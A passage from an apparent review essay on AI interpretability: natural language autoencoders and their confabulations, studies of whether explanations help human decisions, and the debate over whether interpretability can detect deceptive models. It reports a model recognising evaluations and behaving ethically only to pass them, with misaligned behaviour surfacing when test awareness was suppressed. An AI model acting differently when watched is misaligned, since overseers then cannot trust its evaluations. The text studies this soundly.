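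Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions can also reveal information a model has but does not report well. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, to identify a writer's native language, a writer's age group or a book's historical period. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might learn more by asking it about the text.

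### How much of the text is invented

NLA descriptions contain many *confabulations*, fluent claims that are false or have no basis in what they describe. At the line break in the rabbit couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims that the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA made about ordinary texts. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a study from the MATS research training programme, gives their figures:

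| Kind of claim | Example, for a text about Korean history | Share supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions someone called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes rather than rely on single statements. However, neighbouring activations share much of their content, so a repeated claim is weaker evidence than the same claim from an independent source.

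Further training did not reduce confabulation in the Claude NLAs. The researchers had some reason to expect that it would, because deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three smaller models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for downloadable models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

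Yet a reader who saw only these descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One source text gives Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of a performer with the stage name Jonn Hart. The description gave three invented names but correctly conveyed that the text was about to state someone's real name. A description can therefore be informative even when most of its details are wrong.

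The MATS study shows even more clearly that a good reconstruction does not require true statements. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with a normal warm start and one with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Claims judged true after training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

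With the normal warm start, the share of true claims had fallen from 21% during the main training. The researchers suspect that a few correct elements account for most of the FVE. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA whose warm start used only the closing paragraph of each summary, which concerns that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. This was a small model with a small training set. The Claude NLA made many more true claims but had a lower FVE, 0.61, so comparing the scores would not have shown which NLA was more believable.

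All these error rates concern claims about the text the model was reading. They may slightly overstate the problem, because a description can correctly report something the model expects that has not yet appeared, such as the word "rabbit" at the line break. They also do not measure how often an NLA is wrong about the model's own processing, which is what someone seeking an explanation most wants to know.

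Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded statements a judge could verify from the text and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. Lek and colleagues instead rewarded descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations, which limited the growth in confabulation. Neither method directly rewards true statements about what an activation does.

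### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this gap is built into the method. They imagine a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second half claims to explain what the activation does. If someone replaced that explanation with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstructed activation, so a false explanation could score as well as a true one.

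Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that a high reconstruction score proves a description true, and they support each case study with other evidence. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that this score is still the main criterion NLA users apply. The argument seems correct as a criticism of that practice, and the experiment with false summaries supports it.

The editing experiments are harder for Šekrst and Geld to dismiss. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation changed Claude's choice of numbers, which suggests that the wording matters. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word only makes the reconstructor produce a different activation. If so, the experiment shows that this activation affects the choice, but not that it is a *belief* about rewards. It could equally represent the instructions in the prompt or a tendency towards even numbers.

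The experiment can't establish a belief, as they say, but the description led to a prediction about what would happen if the state changed, and the prediction came true. They accept the same kind of evidence as the best available standard in the case of Dallas and Texas. The intervention, not the reconstruction score, therefore gives real support to the few claims that researchers have tested this way. Nearly all the other sentences that an NLA writes have no such support.

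Šekrst and Geld also object to the usual advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Researchers could check the language fault in the training data, but they have no comparable record of whether Claude recognised a test or had a hidden goal. The state that the NLA describes as test awareness might instead represent an artificial-looking prompt or a benchmark's format. Consistent with this worry, two of 50 ordinary programming conversations counted as showing awareness, and both were about *designing* evaluations, so the measure can respond to testing as a topic. But the measure stayed low on real requests that Anthropic had flagged as harmful, which can look much like safety tests.

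As a remedy, they propose that reports list the identifying and explanatory parts of each description separately. Researchers would then edit an explanatory clause and see whether the reconstruction changed. If the reconstruction stayed the same, they would mark the clause as unverified. Otherwise, they would apply the difference between the two reconstructions to the model, as in the rhyme experiment, and check whether the output changed as the clause implied.

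### Do descriptions help predict behaviour?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether these tools help someone work out why a model behaved as it did. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, saying that a function returned values from 2 to 9 when the true range was 2 to 11. The cause was the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

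They collected many such cases, gave Claude Opus 4.8 each conversation with a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Access to an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The NLA's descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But among the changes that altered the behaviour, only 0.6% had descriptions that explicitly presented one as the cause of the other.

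This result is to be expected if NLAs identify states without explaining them. Three of the study's four authors also worked on the original NLA paper. The result does not show that NLAs are useless, because Opus could already read the conversation, which often clearly contained the cause, and the rules did not allow it to edit descriptions and intervene. NLAs may help more when the cause is not visible in the text, as with the hidden motive. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that Opus could also guess the causes in four of the original case studies, including the language fault and the rigged tool, from a description of the behaviour alone. Knowing the cause makes it easier to describe the behaviour in a way that points to it, but the result suggests that researchers should ask a model for guesses before using an NLA.

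### Which states can be put into words at all

An NLA produces a description for any activation it receives, even if the activation does not correspond to anything the model could say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026) looked for the states that a model is ready to express. According to the blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how strongly a pattern in an activation affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call the set of patterns it finds the "J-space".

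The model can use these patterns for many purposes. Once the pattern for "France" is active, for example, the model can name the country's capital, currency or continent. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in the human brain, but the J-space's usefulness for explanation does not depend on whether the comparison with the brain holds.

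Most of what a language model does does not use the J-space. According to Anthropic, fluent writing, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts do not involve it, and Claude still conversed normally when researchers blocked it. However, Claude lost abilities that Anthropic calls "higher-order", including working through intermediate steps without writing them down. A plain-language account may therefore work better for the "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin than for the processing that makes a sentence grammatical.

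The patterns in the J-space are also smaller in magnitude than other patterns in the same activations. Training could therefore give an NLA little incentive to describe them, because squared error penalises mistakes about large patterns more heavily. Consistent with this, Bazzani and Mossing found that after the early stages of training on Qwen3-8B, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

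## Do explanations help the people who read them?

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the reader. In most experiments, people who received explanations with an AI system's advice decided no more accurately than people who received simpler help, and they often followed wrong advice more readily. Explanations have helped mainly when readers could easily use them to check the system's answer.

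### Understanding, trust, accuracy and reliance

Experiments on explanations measure at least four things. A test of *understanding* might ask people to predict the model's output (simulatability with a human observer) or to say which inputs the model uses. *Trust* is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Decision accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct. To measure *appropriate reliance*, researchers must count separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

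An explanation can increase people's trust in a system while making their decisions less accurate. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications using software that gives the right advice on 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All advice followed | 80 | 92 |
| **Correct decisions** | **72 + 12 = 84** | **76 + 4 = 80** |

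With explanations, the officer follows the software in 12 more cases and would probably say she trusts it more. But she makes four more mistakes and does no better than the software alone.

The result depends on how accurate the software is. If its advice were right in 95 cases and the officer followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the explanations would raise her accuracy from 88.5% to about 91%. An explanation that merely persuades people can therefore look helpful in a study where the AI is much better than its users. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this weakness in eight earlier studies that reported benefits from explanations. In one of them, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

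Appropriate reliance is hard to define. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two identical loan applications that receive identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so judged by outcomes, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. They propose asking instead whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. This is fairer to someone making a single decision, but over many decisions, counting how often people follow correct and incorrect advice still shows whether explanations have made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

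### Showing people how a simple model works

The best-known experiments were done before chatbots were in common use, and most tested much simpler systems. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments using a model that added up a fixed amount for each input variable. Some participants saw a model with two variables and others one with eight. Some also saw the amounts, while others saw only the model's estimate. The estimates were practically the same in every case, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

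People who saw the amounts in the two-variable model were best at predicting its estimates. They did not follow it any more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box, although most would have done better by copying either model. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the visible model, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

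The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who were shown the model's workings could have spotted the mistake from that figure, but they corrected the estimate *less* than people who weren't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In a later experiment they added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared, which suggests that the workings had distracted people from noticing this themselves.

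Explanations do not always improve people's understanding of a model. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested whether people could identify which properties of artificial animal pictures a model relied on. The researchers built the pictures so that they knew the correct answers. Two advanced explanation methods did not significantly outperform a simple display based only on the model's outputs, although the one that showed counterfactual pictures did help people find the strongest bias.

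Explanation tools can also mislead developers, even though companies build the tools for them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Bansal and colleagues cite related evidence that explanations can lead data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. LIME did help students notice that a classifier was using snow to identify wolves, but snow is easy to recognise in a picture, whereas people reading a chart of Shapley values need to know what the values mean.

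### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were, so that it would not have an advantage. In two tasks, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the explanations highlighted words that influenced the AI's answer. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the explanations were short arguments written by a person. Some participants received the AI's answer and a confidence score, and others also received an explanation.

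On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when the AI showed a confidence score, and 88% when it also highlighted words that supported its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve results on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out, as they might in the loan example.

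The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The AI made most of its mistakes there on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed early that it was unreliable and learned to ignore it.

Highlights chosen by a person did no better than the AI's own, so poor explanations do not seem to be the whole problem. On the beer reviews, however, 70% of participants found the AI useful with the human-chosen highlights, compared with 57% when it showed only a confidence score. A company that tested its explanations by asking customers whether they liked them would have seen an improvement.

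### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals have knowledge that crowdworkers lack, so they might be better at using an explanation to catch an AI's mistake. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. They had to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The study gave 226 clinicians an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 clinicians predictions without them.

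Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a study in which a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4% compared with no AI. That gain is the combined effect of the model's advice and its explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent the decline.

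The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The students who saw the snow were looking for faults in the classifier because they had to decide whether to trust it. The clinicians, however, had to diagnose a patient. A highlighted patch of bone would at most have given them a reason to ignore the AI, and they would still have had to make the diagnosis themselves.

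The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias, including this one. In another of the eight, 118 people without medical expertise reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction with counterfactual explanations than with LIME. These results are worthwhile, but they do not show that the explanations would improve diagnosis.

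Some positive results come from studies whose design made a negative result very unlikely. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, as its researchers acknowledge. In the loan example, this would mean counting the four extra pieces of correct advice the officer followed and leaving out the eight extra pieces of wrong advice the officer also followed.

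### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer, so its explanations are more likely than highlighted words to persuade readers of a wrong one. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. Ajwani and colleagues (2025) call this "adversarial helpfulness", because the explanation helps the wrong answer look right. Whether the explanation is faithful makes little difference, because a model could accurately report the bad reasoning that led it to a wrong answer and still convince its reader.

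In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested which parts of a response affect how much people rely on it. In a controlled experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a language model. People relied more on responses that included supporting details, whether the responses were right or wrong, which replicates the earlier finding with newer systems. But they relied less on wrong responses that came with sources or had explanations that contradicted themselves.

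Both of these cues give readers something to check. Readers can compare a claim with its cited source, if the source is real and they open it. They can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, but this is a less dependable safeguard, because a developer could train a model to contradict itself less often without reducing its errors, which would deprive users of a useful warning.

Most of this evidence concerns laypeople. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may see through technical-sounding reasoning that convinces a patient. That is plausible when the error is obvious and in the doctor's own field, but the clinicians in the *JAMA* study were also working in their own field.

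### What the pooled results show

Single experiments can mislead, so it helps to combine them. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

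People working with an AI did much better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). When the person was better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both ($g = 0.46$). When the AI was better, adding the person tended to make things worse ($g = -0.54$). One of the pooled studies found both patterns with the same design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
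|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. They conclude that researchers might put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI systems divide the work.

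That advice may go too far. The analysis mostly compares experiments that used explanations with separate experiments that did not, and these differed in many other ways. The average effect could also be near zero because some explanations help and others do harm. The results varied far more than chance would produce. Vaccaro and colleagues expected the effect of explanations to depend on other factors, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this. Their search also ended in mid-2023, so it included little about current chatbots. The analysis is still strong evidence against assuming that an explanation will improve decisions.

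*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis, 2025), a later meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a moderate positive correlation between trust and explainability. This fits with the null result on accuracy, since the loan officer in the example also trusted the software more.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI's advice by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so it made sense for people to skip it. This account is more hopeful than the view that people follow wrong advice because they cannot think critically about an AI, since better explanations may not help if that view is right.

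In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, and this route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

On small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance because people could easily solve these mazes themselves. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The researchers also expected an effect on medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

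The form of the explanation also mattered. A list of directions ("left, up, right...") contained the same information as the highlighted route but worked no better than no explanation, since people had to trace each step. In another version, the route turned blue where it went through a wall. Nobody who saw this version followed the AI's wrong advice, but only 15 people saw it. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

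These results show that overreliance is not inevitable, but they come from an unusually favourable setting in which every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. A chatbot's argument for a wrong answer might contain no flaw, or one that only an expert could find.

### Explanations as a way to verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. A highlighted route through a maze helps because the route takes a long time to find but little time to check. A quotation can also help. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader needs nothing more to verify the answer. But if it says that a film review is positive and highlights some praise in the opening lines, the reader still has to read to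 the end, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A valid route through the maze proves that the exit is right even if the AI found the exit in some other way. A faithful list of a model's weights would not help a doctor judge whether a patient has pneumonia. Fok and Weld apply their claim only to people deciding whether to accept an answer, not to developers or auditors.

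Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 combinations of study and task. In 21, the person and the AI together did not beat the better of the two alone. In three they did, but they also did so without explanations. The remaining five showed a clear benefit from explanations, and Fok and Weld classify the explanations in these five, and only these, as allowing verification.

Such a perfect split deserves some suspicion, because they classified the explanations after the results were known. They decided that the arguments for the law school questions in Bansal's study, which both of them had worked on, did not allow verification. Yet a short argument about a logic question seems at least as easy to check as the written justifications for quiz answers, which they counted as verifiable. If researchers can decide afterwards whether an explanation allowed checking, the theory could be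 made to fit any result.

The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers set in advance how much effort checking would take. Fok and Weld also make a testable prediction about a task where the reader must find which of three exits has the shortest route. Showing the shortest routes to all three exits should help, but showing only the route to the recommended exit should not, because the reader cannot compare it with the others.

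The other results mostly fit this account. The amounts in the apartment model showed how it reached a price but not what the apartment was worth, and a saliency map does not show whether a scan contains a tumour. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment did let people check the answers. The *JAMA* study is harder to fit, because the highlighted bone density could not confirm a diagnosis but could have exposed a faulty model. Fok and Weld accept this as a second way for an explanation to help, but say it seldom works in practice. A bad answer often comes with a reasonable-looking explanation, and a correct answer sometimes comes with a bad one, which may lead the reader to reject the answer.

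Alice's loan suggests an addition to the theory. Nobody can verify today whether she will repay, so no explanation could prove the software's recommendation right. But the software's stated reason, her short time at her address, would still let the loan officer find the mistake, because the officer can check it and the recommendation depends on it. The explanation does have to be faithful for this purpose, because correcting the address would not change the recommendation if the software had based it on something else.

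### Confidence scores and prompts to think first

Explanations also have to be judged against simpler forms of help, most obviously a statement of how sure the AI is. In Bansal's study, people who saw the AI's answer with a confidence score did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. The study does not show that the score caused the improvement, because no group saw the answer without it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither displaying confidence nor giving explanations made a significant difference across the experiments they pooled.

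A confidence score is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores before using them. Even with a calibrated score, readers cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, just as they cannot tell from an overall track record. But a score is quick to read, and it contains no claim about the model's reasons that could be false.

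The researchers also tried combining the two approaches. When the AI was confident, it explained only its own answer, and when it was unsure, it also presented the case for its second choice. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped. But doubting a wrong answer helps only if the person can then find the right one, and people's accuracy did not improve significantly.

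Another approach is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people noticed the unusual number of bathrooms because they had looked at the apartment first. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

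Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such prompts in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including a delay before the AI's advice appeared. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the prompts reduced overreliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose designs by customer satisfaction would tend to reject the most effective ones.

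## What would even an accurate explanation leave unsettled?

If an explanation is entirely faithful, and its reader understands it and checks whatever she can, she knows why the model gave its output. That knowledge does not settle whether the output was correct or fair, or whether the model will behave well on the next case.

### A true account of the model can be false about the world

In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues studied neural networks that had learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training. Saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the image edges and on laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body. The maps were accurate about this, since swapping the marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images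 had come from different sources, so anything that revealed an image's source also predicted the diagnosis. At new hospitals, where this coincidence no longer held, the networks lost about half their performance.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, use this case to argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not together reveal how a phenomenon works. They picture a chain,

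$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

where $f$ is the phenomenon, $h^*$ is the model that approximates it, and $g^*$ is the explanation that approximates the model. A test of reliability compares the model's predictions with real outcomes. A test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither compares the model's workings with those of the disease. The saliency maps marked a laterality marker in the same way as a patch of lung, and only someone who knew where the images came from, or what radiologists look for, could tell which one mattered medically.

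Testing at new hospitals exposed the fault in this case, but it might not expose every such fault. The way patients are positioned for the X-ray might correlate with their diagnosis at every hospital the researchers can reach. A model that relied on posture could then make the same predictions on every available image as one that relied on diseased tissue, and their accuracy scores would be identical. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which feature a model used, but the available data would contain no such image. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and they would only think to do so if they already suspected that the model was using posture as a sign of disease.

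A model that correctly predicts every possible case may still work differently from the thing it predicts. For example, a perfect account of a calculator's circuits would not explain how children add, even if both always gave the same answers.

One reply is that designers can build known causes into a model so that it can only learn mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe the world correctly, but they point out that the designers supplied the causal structure themselves. The argument seems sound, but it is less of a problem for science than one might expect, because a faithful explanation can still suggest a hypothesis, and careful scientists already consult other evidence before they claim to have found a mechanism.

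*To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support, warns that busy clinicians are more at risk of mistaking a correlation in an explanation for a cause. The readable pneumonia model, for example, described its hospitals' records correctly, but its curve for asthma did not describe the disease itself.

### A reason is not a justification

Suppose the bank tells Alice, truthfully, that its software refused her because many borrowers in her postcode had defaulted. She now knows why, but she can still object that the bank should not judge her by her neighbours' defaults. The explanation describes the rule the software applied, but it does not justify using that rule, and neither would a more detailed explanation that listed every weight in the model.

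A defensible rule can also produce a wrong decision. An applicant rejected for low income might have repaid every instalment. A true explanation may make a poor rule look more considered than it is, because people tend to assume that somebody has examined and approved a stated reason. The bank's software may have learned the postcode rule from old data without anyone at the bank choosing it.

The best reply is that Alice could not have objected to the postcode rule without knowing about it. On this view, an explanation is part of what makes a procedure fair, whatever the outcome. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A model might rank patients for a scarce treatment by accurately predicting how long each would live with it. A patient at the bottom of the list might accept the prediction but dispute whether expected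 years of life should decide who gets treated, especially if a disability shortens hers.

This reply seems right that explanations are needed, but it makes them a requirement for fairness, not evidence that a decision is fair. The patient also needs a standard for judging the ranking and someone with the authority to change it. If the hospital has never decided whether disability may count, explaining the model will only show that the question is still open.

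### Finding no fault does not prove there is none

An explanation can be accurate in everything it includes and still omit the part of the model that matters. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify a model as safe by looking inside it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for such inspection in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He describes the long-term aim as a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He argues that testing a model's behaviour is not enough because a deceptive model would hide its deceit, and he compares such testing to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

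Amodei concedes that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, though he expects there are millions. They had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. He also accepts that there is a gap between theory and practical use and that developers need other safeguards. He thinks it is too early for governments to require such scans, because nobody could say what a law should ask companies to do.

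Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied a few weeks later in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He had once believed that looking inside models was the only reliable way to detect deception. He now thinks that critics of behavioural tests apply a double standard, because interpretability has equally serious problems. The tools miss things, and a model may contain a long tail of untidy special cases. Above all, he sees no way to show that a model contains *no* mechanism for deception, since it is unclear whether a researcher would have to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%.

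The value of a clean scan depends on the scan's detection rate. Suppose that 10 models in 100 have a hidden tendency to deceive, and that the scan never raises a false alarm. If it catches 8 of the 10, then 2 of the 92 models that pass are deceptive, so a clean scan reduces the risk from 10% to about 2%. If it catches only 2 of the 10, then 8 of the 98 models that pass are deceptive, and the risk is still about 8%. Researchers can measure the detection rate on faults they have planted, and Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams found a planted fault. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, and nobody can count the faults that every method has missed.

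A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem by running only that part and discarding the rest, along with anything hiding in it. Another commenter answered that, as far as he knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. A further concern in the replies was that thousands of rules might each make sense and still do something unexpected together. The proposal would change the argument if anyone could carry it out, but that is a long way off.

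Nanda also concedes that his forecast is uncertain, particularly because future AI systems might do the research themselves. He does not claim that behavioural tests are reliable either. He wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards, and he is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is deceptive than to show that it is not.

An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives both sides some support. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, Anthropic's existing tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Amodei can say that work on the model's internals corrected a false result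 from behavioural tests, but Nanda can reply that the correction was only partial, so the true rate is still unknown, and that it required very little understanding of the model.

Both men want more of this research and neither would rely on it alone, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda has the stronger argument on the narrower question, because even if Anthropic meets its goal, a scan that detects *most* problems cannot establish that a particular model has none.

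### Does tested performance matter more?

If explanations leave so much open, it may be better to measure how well a system works. The philosopher Alex John London argued this for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Like Chen's report, he points to treatments that doctors use without knowing why they work. *“Just” accuracy?* quotes his observation that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine." In his view, patients need demonstrated accuracy most.

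Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people examine a model's general behaviour, but objects to using them for individual patients because a clinician usually cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible and has to fall back on intuition.

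Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem with images. If a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model has recognised the kidney or some other pattern there. The meaning of a glucose value in a health record is clear, so a doctor who sees that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless has a good reason to distrust its prediction. They also argue that a hospital doesn't have to choose between testing and explanations. Developers could use explanations to discard a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

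Their most important point is about what trials miss. Trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients, and can soon be out of date. They are also too small to detect rare failures. If a system fails dangerously in one patient in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. Over a million patients, the system would fail about 100 times. Explanations alone do not solve this, because somebody has to look at the right one at the right moment, and in the *JAMA* study, explanations that openly displayed a model's bias did not protect clinicians. But an explanation gives a doctor at least a chance to notice a rare failure when it happens.

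The comparison with drugs is also weak because a drug acts on much the same human body in every hospital, whereas the X-ray networks lost about half their performance when used in other hospitals. A model's trial result may therefore be valid only where the trial was run. Cinà and colleagues instead compare models to radiography machines, which only trained specialists may operate because someone has to know how they can go wrong.

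London's side also argues that insisting on explanations may reduce accuracy. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, a recent paper, offers limited evidence on this. Only 18.8% of the studies it reviewed used any explanation method. On a measure of how closely the model's outline of a tumour matched the reference outline, where 1 is a perfect match, those studies averaged 0.916 and the rest averaged 0.891. The difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.498$). Most of the explanations were heat maps made after training, which leave the model unchanged and so could hardly have made it less accurate. The figures therefore provide little evidence about the risk of losing accuracy when a hospital replaces a complicated model with a readable one.

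Testing seems to deserve priority over explanation when someone can measure the outcome that matters and conditions stay the same. A well-tested model without explanations is safer than an untested model with good ones. Explanations matter more when failures are rare, conditions change, or people dispute the rule itself, as with Alice's postcode.

### Do we ask more of AI than of people?

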